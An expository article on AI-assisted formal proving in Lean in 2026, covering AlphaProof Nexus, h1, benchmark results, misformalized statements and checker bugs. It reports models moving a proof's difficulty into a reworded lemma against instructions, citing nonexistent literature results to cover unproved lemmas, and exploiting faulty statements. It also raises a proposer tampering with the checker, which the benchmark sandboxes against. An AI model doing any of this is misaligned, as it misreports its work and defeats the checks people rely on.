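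Formal proving now takes much less computing on easier problems. Kripner and Straka trained their system with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. It solved 50.8% of MiniF2F, a standard test of olympiad and undergraduate problems, but it can't yet solve full olympiad problems. Seed-Prover, which builds on a large language model, solves 99.6% of MiniF2F. *Reap* (2026) describes a small prover with its own value estimate that can make 32 attempts at each of the test's 244 problems in about three hours on 32 graphics chips, or less than half a chip-hour per problem. Most universities still can't supply the 500 TPU-days that AlphaProof's own method can take on one problem.

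The restriction to competition mathematics is the limitation that has eased most. In July 2024 someone on the forum asked whether AlphaProof could already be tried on research problems. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, said no, and added that the interesting theorems in his area could not yet even be stated in Lean. Kim Morrison, another forum member, was more hopeful and expected mathematicians to start by handing over small lemmas that they believed but hadn't proved. Progress was faster than either of them predicted, and a little over two years later AI completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

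## AlphaProof Nexus: general language models working with Lean

AlphaProof's network works only inside Lean, where it suggests tactics and estimates how much of a proof is left. By the start of 2026, general language models had become good enough at mathematics to plan proofs of open problems. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that mathematicians regard this as the first Erdős problem that an AI system fully resolved on its own.

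Google DeepMind followed in May with AlphaProof Nexus. Its main proposer is Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, and AlphaProof is an optional tool.

### Four agents

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes four versions of the system. Each starts from a Lean file that states a theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may change. A *sketch* is any version of the file that compiles, usually with `sorry` still in place of the proofs of some goals.

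The *basic agent* is a loop between Gemini and Lean. Gemini edits the file, Lean compiles it after every edit, and any error message goes back to Gemini. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, Gemini adds a comment summarising what it tried, and a new session starts from there. Several copies run in parallel without sharing anything, and all stop when one finds a proof.

The second agent can also send unproved goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report that it failed. AlphaProof runs only a short search here, typically 400 rounds, and doesn't train on variants of the problem. The third agent doesn't use AlphaProof but maintains a shared population of sketches, as AlphaEvolve does with programs, so that one copy of Gemini can continue another's work. The *full-featured agent* has both AlphaProof and the population.

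All four accept a finished proof only if it passes SafeVerify, a tool similar to Comparator. SafeVerify checks that the proof is of the original statement and uses no forbidden axioms.

### A run on problem 125

Let *A* be the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and let *B* be the same in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). Problem 125, which had been open since 1996, is to determine how common the sums *a* + *b* are, with *a* from *A* and *b* from *B*. The agent solved a version that the team had settled on after correcting an earlier reading of the word "density". In this version, the question is whether the share of numbers below *N* that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level for all large *N*. Small cases suggest that it does, since the first number that isn't such a sum is 62.

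The Lean file left the answer blank. In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues show, Gemini reasoned for five minutes, filled in "False", and wrote a proof sketch that relied on four unproved lemmas. AlphaProof worked on them for ten minutes and proved three. The fourth, that the sums have lower density zero, restated the whole problem.

Gemini described this lemma in its notes as "too monolithic" and split off two smaller claims, one that some power of 3 is very close to some power of 4, and another that limits the number of sums at that scale. After a few more edits, AlphaProof took under three minutes to prove everything that was left, and the proof passed the final check.

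The argument is short enough to give in outline. Powers of 3 and 4 are never equal (apart from 1), but their ratio can be as close to 1 as one likes. For example, 3<sup>5</sup> is 243 and 4<sup>4</sup> is 256. Suppose for simplicity that the two powers were both equal to some number *M*. Cutting off the last digits of *a* and *b* gives *a* = *Ma*′ + *r* and *b* = *Mb*′ + *s*, where *a*′ is in *A* and *b*′ is in *B*. Because the digits of *r* and *s* are all 0 or 1, *r* is less than *M*/2 and *s* is less than *M*/3. Therefore

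$$a+b = M(a'+b') + (r+s), \qquad r+s < \tfrac56 M.$$

Every sum below *MN* comes from a smaller sum *a*′ + *b*′ below *N* and a remainder that can take only about five sixths of the *M* possible values. So the share of numbers below *MN* that are sums is at most about five sixths of the share below *N*. Repeating this with new powers brings the share arbitrarily close to zero. The actual proof accounts for the small difference between the powers and shows only that the share falls by 1% each time, which is enough for the same conclusion.

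### Ranking unfinished proofs

Evolutionary search needs a score for each proof sketch, but Lean shows only whether a sketch compiles and whether it still contains a `sorry`, which marks an unproved claim. Counting unproved claims would be misleading because the starting file has only one, and splitting the hard lemma in problem 125 increased the count even though it brought the proof closer.

The agents with a shared population therefore use a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank seven sketches at a time. It is instructed to consider whether the remaining goals are plausible, the strategy is clear, and the approach is new. Under these instructions, a sketch may leave out routine steps but not the main idea. A sketch with routine gaps counts as better than one with no gaps and a dead-end strategy, even if AlphaProof has failed to fill the gaps.

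The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. It estimates a strength λ for each sketch and sets

$$\text{Elo} = 1200 + 400\log_{10}\lambda.$$

The chance that one sketch ranks above another is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, which gives a chance of 10 in 11.

To choose what to work on next, the system takes the 64 sketches with the highest ratings and rescales those ratings to run from 0 to 1. It then picks the sketch with the highest value of

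$$q + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{V}}{v+1},$$

where *q* is the rescaled rating, *v* is how often the system has already picked that sketch, and *V* is the total number of picks among the 64. AlphaProof's search balances past results and exploration in much the same way. Suppose *V* is 400. The top sketch, with *q* = 1 and 19 earlier picks, gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. A sketch with *q* = 0.5 and only three earlier picks gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so it goes first.

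The ratings are one model's judgement of another's work and can be wrong. Overrating a sketch wastes money but does not affect whether SafeVerify accepts it.

Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the top-rated sketches for a random sample of problems that the agent had failed to solve, and found two common faults. The first was moving the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that slightly reworded the theorem, as in the first sketch for problem 125. This kept happening even though the instructions to Gemini explicitly prohibited it. The second was leaving a lemma unproved and describing it as an established result from the literature when no such result existed.

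The rating model gave its highest ratings to sketches that left out the main idea, although it was supposed to mark them down. Rankings are relative, so this may partly reflect a lack of better sketches. A referee reading an ordinary paper might well accept a confident reference to a known theorem, but in Lean the lemma remains unproved while it contains a `sorry`, even if a comment cites the theorem.

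### Nine statements from seven problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full-featured agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures written in Lean. It settled nine for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the 344 failures. The agent also settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years. In an optimisation project, it chose an algorithm's step sizes and proved how fast the resulting algorithm converges.

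Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős problems, later reassessed the nine results with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from only seven problems and consider four of these unambiguously resolved:

| Problem | What the agent settled | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two of its three parts | Open |
| 26 | A variant | Resolved |
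| 125 | The main question | Resolved |
| 138 | A variant | Open |
| 152 | The main question | Resolved |
| 741 | Both parts, under one reading of "density" | Listed as solved, but another reading is open |
| 846 | The main question | Resolved |

The agent solved a variant of Problem 138 that is much easier than the main question. The problem concerns the van der Waerden number *W*(*k*), the smallest *N* such that colouring the numbers 1 to *N* red or blue always produces *k* equally spaced numbers of the same colour. The agent proved in about half a page that *W*(*k* + 1) is at least *W*(*k*) + *k*, so the gaps between successive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit. Bloom included the main question, about how fast *W*(*k*) itself grows, in FrontierMath Erdős because it was still open.

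The two parts of problem 12 had been open for 56 years, and several mathematicians had published partial results. The answer to the second part implies the answer to the first, although the agent proved them separately. After Google DeepMind shared the proofs, it emerged that a minor change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would have answered both. Lean can confirm that the proofs are correct, but experts have to judge how much they add.

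The agent also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean, and proved 44. To guard against mistranslation, the agent first had to prove that each sequence's Lean definition gave the right opening terms. People then reviewed the 44 statements.

### How much the plain loop can do

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the other agents on the nine Erdős statements that the full-featured agent had solved. The basic agent, with 100 attempts at each, solved all nine. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but it cost about twice as much on most of the others. This choice of statements favours the full-featured agent, because the basic agent might also have solved some of the 344 that the full-featured agent missed.

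The choice of language model mattered far more. The basic loop solved none of the nine problems when the researchers ran it with two smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof on its own also solved none, even with about 64 hours of chip time per problem.

Meta's h1 system tests whether a better loop could do without the extra machinery. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, gave the model tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments of a proof. When a proof fails the final check, a language model summarises the progress and mistakes so far, and the work continues from there. They compared h1 with Nexus using the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five Erdős problems:

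| System | Solve rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| Nexus basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Nexus full-featured agent | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

The five problems do not include problem 125, on which all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean timed out. The full-featured Nexus agent therefore still has an advantage on at least one hard problem.

With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled eight of 236 statements that Formal Conjectures listed as open. One is that *W*(*k*) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 2<sup>k</sup>. h1 also disproved the collection's Lean statement of the Poincaré conjecture, which was false because it was missing a hypothesis. Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture itself two decades ago.

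### Newer models on the same conjectures

General models can now do much better on the OEIS conjectures. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) turned the 492 Lean statements into a benchmark and ran each model in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining budget. The most expensive models ran on only a random subset of 100 conjectures.

| Proposer | Limit per conjecture | Share settled |
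|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | Not comparable | 9% (44 of 492) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $50 | 22% of 492 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 26% of 492 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% (147 of 492) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $200 | 43% of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44% of 100 |

Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures settled by roughly ten percentage points. Neither giving models a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor using a more elaborate agent made a difference. Mathematicians have probably given most of the conjectures little attention. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific contributor, proposed 37% of the conjectures.

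The increase from 44 to 147 can't all be due to the simpler loop, because Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of it may also come from faulty statements. People reviewed the 44 statements that Nexus had settled, but Adamczewski used all 492 translations without checking them. When he rechecked Opus 4.8's results with Comparator, the total fell to 144. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two solutions that SafeVerify had run out of resources to check.

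In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026), a discussion on an integer-sequence mailing list, readers found other faulty statements. One conjecture said that a certain term exists for every positive integer *n*. The Lean version also included zero, and a model disproved it by taking *n* = 0. A separate model that summarised the proofs flagged the mismatch. The solver was instructed only to settle the Lean statement, and it received the same credit whether or not that statement matched the conjecture. Adamczewski advised readers to be sceptical of any conjecture that a model had settled at a cost of less than $5.

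FrontierMath Erdős is much harder, because Bloom chose its 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, or 3%, within the $300 limit. At that rate, each success costs about $10,000 once the failed attempts are included. Further attempts with larger budgets settled three more and brought the total cost to over $220,000. In one of these, GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931, which is the first problem in Bloom's catalogue. Erdős had conjectured that if no two different selections from a set of *n* positive whole numbers have the same total, then the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>.

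Formalising a proof can take an enormous amount of work, which may hold these scores down. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem. An OpenAI model disproved it in 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem the argument relied on.

AI mathematics has advanced a great deal since the 3% score in September. By October 29, the online list for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark showed solutions to 17 of the 68 conjectures. The list counts solutions by anyone, including people, and many came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month, so the 17 solutions are not a model's score under the $300 limit. In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open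 problems in the previous few months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

### Deciding when to give up

When a checker rejects a proof, the rejection doesn't show whether another hour of work would produce a good one. Language models seem to be poor judges of this and often give up too early. Moalla and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 algebra problems at the level of a doctoral exam or harder. It solved 63 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 73 in Claude Code with h1's Lean tools and instructions added, and 83 in h1 itself. In Claude Code, the model decides when it has finished, so it could stop without submitting its proof to the checker or give up after a rejection. In h1, a rejection automatically starts another round, and the work ends only when the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out. One successful run took 1,123 rounds.

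The instructions can also keep a model from giving up too easily. Those for h1 tell the model not to give up just because a problem is open. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with these detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, although the detailed instructions also explained the tools and the rules. The basic Nexus agent's instructions urge Gemini to believe in its ability and mention George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

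Models still estimate how best to use a limited budget. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model can look up how much money and time it has left, and GPT-6 Astra paced its work accordingly. But OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the display was wrong and showed about $160 spent when the true figure was $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model might have behaved differently if it had been shown its true budget. The error could have changed how many conjectures it settled, but could not have affected the correctness of the accepted proofs.

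### Proposers that can describe themselves

Lean can accept a proof from a model that knows nothing about itself, but the proposers here, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, can all explain what a language model is, how companies train one and why they test it. Nexus makes some use of self-description by having Gemini write notes on its own attempts for later sessions.

Someone who wanted a system that is good at mathematics but has little situational awareness might therefore look for a different proposer. AlphaProof comes closest among these systems, because it outputs tactics and can't describe itself. On its own, it solved none of the nine Erdős statements. But the two smaller Gemini models, which are general models, also solved none, so AlphaProof's failure doesn't show that research mathematics requires self-knowledge. None of these experiments tested a model as capable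 as Gemini 3.1 Pro but without its knowledge of AI.

Recognising a test doesn't help a proposer get a false theorem past a sound checker, but the proposer could look for bugs in the software around the checker or tamper with its own copy of Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore run the model and Comparator in separate environments without network access and pass only the text of the proof between them.

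## OpenAI's 722 papers: whether the checked statement is the intended one

SafeVerify and Comparator can confirm that a Lean proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. A statement that doesn't match is called a *misformalization*. Experts can often catch one by reading the code, but they had far more to read after October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers from an unreleased model.

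OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). So roughly 9% of the problems led to a published result. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among the 372. Most of the others are general proofs, which nobody can confirm by inspecting a single object.

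By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI promised to add more and warned in its notes on the release that results without one might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

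### Papers whose main theorem is missing from the Lean code

Number theorist Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what to ask about a Lean project, especially an AI-generated one, before believing a theorem because Lean checked it. Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, then whether the code compiles. Because a file with a `sorry` still compiles, a reader also needs the list of axioms and a tool such as Comparator. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run these tests on OpenAI's release, though Buzzard had no reason to think the papers would fail them.

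Buzzard reports that of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture is that a number called the multiplicity never gets smaller when one passes from a local ring to a larger ring of a certain kind. The written proof covers every case, with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive result in itself, but Lean would not catch an error in the rest of the argument for Lech's conjecture. A mathematician posting on Mathstodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

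OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company released the papers while some formalizations were still incomplete. But someone who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked its main theorem.

### Statements that are false or too easy

Even when the code does state the main theorem, it can state it wrongly. Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean definition named "FermatsLastTheorem", which states that *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> when all four letters stand for natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. The fix is to require *a* and *b* to be positive. Excluding only the case where *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero would still allow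 0<sup>3</sup> + 1<sup>3</sup> = 1<sup>3</sup>.

Lean compiles the faulty definition because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. Lean would reject any attempted proof of the false statement, so someone trying to prove the theorem would at least get stuck. But a system that may also prove the negation would succeed at once, and Lean would accept its disproof of "FermatsLastTheorem". Mistakenly allowing zero also produced one of the false disproofs among the OEIS conjectures.

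A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is harder to notice, because the proof then goes through. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately put one into a version of the Goldbach conjecture. The statement should say that every even number *n* from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, *p* + *q* = *n*, but it says that (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0. With ordinary subtraction the two would be equivalent, but when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every *n*, since 6 − 20, for example, counts as 0. Lean's online version of Comparator accepted the proof, and all six of its kernel checks passed, which is correct because the proof is valid for the statement as written.

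### What "density" meant

The wording of a problem can also be ambiguous before anyone translates it. If the share of whole numbers below *N* that belong to a set approaches a limit as *N* grows, that limit is the set's *natural density*. The *lower density* is the lowest level that the share keeps returning to in the long run, and the *upper density* is the highest.

The choice of density can matter a lot, as it does for the set of numbers with an odd number of digits. Most numbers below 1,000 have three digits, so the set's share there is about 10/11. Most numbers below 10,000 have four, so the share falls to about 1/11. It keeps moving between those two levels, so the lower density is 1/11, the upper density is 10/11, and there is no natural density. Whether this set "has positive density" depends on which of the three is meant.

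Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus attempted were of this kind. Problem 125, about sums of numbers with restricted digits, concerns whether a particular set has positive density. Problem 741(i) concerns whether a set *A* whose sums *a* + *a*′ have positive density can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The Lean statements first used natural density, and the agent found proofs. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, those proofs led to the original wording being amended to specify lower density in problem 125 and upper density in 741(i). The agent then solved the new versions too.

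Natural density was a reasonable reading, so comparing the Lean code with the original sentence might not have revealed the problem. Only a proof showed that the question under that reading was not the one people cared about. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant. Ben Green, who keeps a well-known list of open problems, was able to clarify his problem 57. After Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, he explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample for the complex case, using a group with three elements, and the agent proved that it worked.

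### Tests, consequences and reading

One safeguard is to prove small facts that should hold if a definition is right, such as the first terms of the OEIS sequences. Tsoukalas and colleagues call these *test lemmas*. Trying particular values checks a whole statement in the same way. Putting zeros into the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem refutes it, and Karazoupis exposed his own false Goldbach theorem by asking its proof for two primes that add up to 20 and getting 3 and 3.

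Test lemmas can confirm that the first terms of a sequence are correct but miss that the conjecture about it has the wrong range. Many definitions in advanced mathematics also have no small cases that a computer can simply evaluate.

Another way to find a mistake is to try to use the statement. A participant in a forum discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive gave the example of `1/2 < 1`. By default, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and rounds the division down, so the statement means that 0 is less than 1. This is true and easy to prove, but it won't help in a later step that needs the fraction one half. Such a mistake shows up only if something later depends on the statement, and usually nothing depends on the main theorem of a new paper yet.

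The remaining safeguard is for people to read the statement and its definitions. For Nexus's Erdős problems, experts checked the Lean statement only after a problem was solved, so they had nine statements to study instead of 353. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard, a public benchmark, favours problems that mostly need definitions already in Mathlib, plus perhaps a page of new ones, which keeps the reading short. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an earlier OpenAI release, in August 2026, included a file that named the Lean statement of each main result, so a reader had 12 statements to check instead of 249 pages. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human peer review had not yet begun.

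### How much there is to read

The length of a Lean proof is a poor guide to how much a person has to read. Lean checks Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a person only has to read the theorem's statement, which is about two lines long and uses only concepts in Mathlib.

Someone still has to run the check. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, and he put it in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where it compiled.

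The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. It is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, with several infinite families and 26 exceptions called *sporadic groups*. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the theorem's meaning depends on definitions in around 5,600 of those lines. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked their definitions in Tau Ceti.

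He considers the proof itself to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Suppose the code meant to define the largest sporadic group, the Monster, defined some other group by mistake. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no sound checker would accept a proof. The proof is less useful for detecting extra groups. If the list contained a group that doesn't belong there, the theorem would still be true, only weaker, and Lean would accept it.

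Even this evidence is missing for the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. In November a proposed addition to Formal Conjectures contained a Lean statement of the conjecture but no proof. That statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary concepts. A mistake in those lines could easily go unnoticed until someone tried to prove the conjecture, and might go unnoticed even then if it made the statement too easy to prove.

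Jason Rute, a researcher in AI and formal proof, warned on the Lean forum that the community was not yet equipped for AI tools that could prove new theorems, or for mathematicians who used them to produce Lean code without knowing Lean well (Rute, 2025).

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. Its AI agents had found a *blow-up* in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A blow-up is a smooth flow that breaks down after a finite time. An AI system had also written a proof in Lean, and Quanta Magazine reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

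Part of the controversy was about which problem OpenAI had solved. The flow in its proof is driven by an external force. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Lean can't settle a disagreement about what the prize problem should have been.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, raised a different objection: the Lean proof is not the proof in OpenAI's paper. They begin with a school-level example of how this can happen. The theorem is that

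$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, and asked for a Lean version. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, whereas *p*(0) is 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true and Lean has checked it, but the proof that the user wrote is still wrong.

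The usual loop between a model and Lean makes it likely that the formal version will depart from the original argument. The model revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the result with the original. If the original has a mistake, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

In the Navier–Stokes proof, Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean code and the paper differ. One is an estimate for a smooth function *F* of two periodic variables. The operator *N* differentiates in a fixed direction, *N*<sup>−1</sup> undoes this, and the norm with index *m* measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order *m*. The two versions are

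$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{m+4} \ \text{ (paper)}, \qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_{m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{m+5} \ \text{ (Lean)}.$$

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. *F* is a sum of waves with frequencies *k*. If *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, the wave with frequency *k* has a size of at most about (1 + |*k*|)<sup>−(m+4)</sup>. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies this by up to about (1 + |*k*|)<sup>m</sup>, and undoing *N* multiplies it by up to about 1 + |*k*|. That leaves (1 + |*k*|)<sup>−3</sup>, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets an exponent of −4, which also gives a finite sum, but its estimate is weaker because it requires more of *F*.

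The other difference is in a lemma showing that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure using only the size of the difference between the solutions, while the bound in the Lean code also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space. The paper cites a known theorem about the Riesz transforms, operators used to calculate pressure from velocity, and the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about them. Perhaps that was easier than proving the cited theorem in Lean.

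Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the blow-up theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they deny that the Lean check is evidence for the written argument. The Lean proof uses the weaker estimate, so the theorem doesn't need the sharper one.

How much this matters depends on what a reader wants. Someone who only wants to know whether a blow-up exists can read the Lean statement and rely on the kernel. Another mathematician might want to use the paper's sharper estimate in new work, and Lean has not checked that estimate. People would also look to the written argument for an explanation of why the flow breaks down. Bastounis and colleagues therefore want the written argument to go through ordinary peer review, and they worry that wrong written proofs could end up in the training data of future models. If an AI system wrote a new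 paper from the Lean proof, someone would still have to check that the text was faithful to the code.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, is less willing to rely on Lean. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't claim to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Few people know many theorems by that standard, with or without Lean, but a certificate does leave out the understanding that comes from studying a result.

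### Whether faithful translation is possible

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the problem can't be completely solved. Imagine a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation

$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>k</sub>. The textbook then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)<sup>2</sup> = *r*<sup>2</sup> + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if there is such an *n*.

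For example, the polynomial *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *n* has a solution for every *n*, namely *x*<sub>1</sub> = *n* and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0. No *n* fits the textbook's definition, so *r* doesn't exist. A Lean translation can still compile, because Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. That makes *r* equal to 1, and the identity holds for 1.

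To translate such remarks faithfully, a program would have to find out whether *n* exists, and no program can do this for every polynomial with nine or more unknowns. Even deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers is in general as hard as the *halting problem* (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no program can solve. A machine that could solve the halting problem could test *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find an *n* for which the equation has no solution, if there was one. If there wasn't, it would search forever, and in general it couldn't know this in advance. Bastounis and colleagues also construct examples, at every level of a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems, that even more powerful imaginary machines couldn't translate faithfully. This is what they mean when they call faithful translation "harder than any computational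 problem".

The theorem applies to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a verdict that none is possible. It doesn't apply to a translator that may say "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy one would often have to do so. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a person may still be able to read a particular statement and see what it means. Similarly, programmers know that most of their programs stop, even though no program can decide this for all programs. The theorem doesn't show that human translators would do better, since people have no general method for solving the halting problem either.

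The translation could also include the missing fact as an assumption, stating that the identity holds if there is a smallest such *n*. This conditional statement is true for every polynomial, and the translator doesn't have to decide whether *n* exists. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the textbook made a claim about a particular number, not a conditional one. But a reader could see the assumption in the Lean statement and question it, whereas a default value of 0 is easy to miss.

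Their practical evidence is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Hales lists the project as a milestone in autoformalization, but some members of the Lean forum who looked at individual books were scathing. The project's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but a reader of that book could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Another reader found that the theorems proved from a book on algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib. The Meta team had tried to check that the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI systems. The forum comments were about particular books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project.

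AI systems can still help with the comparison. After Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which passages worried them, it pointed out both Navier–Stokes differences in a little over three minutes each. The researchers then confirmed the differences by hand, a process they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. A model's list of suspected mismatches gives a person somewhere to start, but it can't rule out others.

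## The 2026 Lean kernel bugs: when the checker is wrong

A misworded statement can mislead people even when Lean's kernel works correctly. In July 2026 the kernel itself turned out to have a bug that let it accept false theorems.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. Starting from 6, repeating the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. It was still open on July 25, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance.

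The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. But it was wrong, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from `False`, so anyone who can prove it can also prove both the Collatz conjecture and its negation.

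The kernel is supposed to check that every expression has the right type, for example that a function on numbers receives a number. It skipped one of these checks when handling *inductive types*, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some inductive types are nested, like a tree that stores its branches as a list of smaller trees. When the kernel translated a nested type into a simpler auxiliary one, it discarded certain arguments without checking them.

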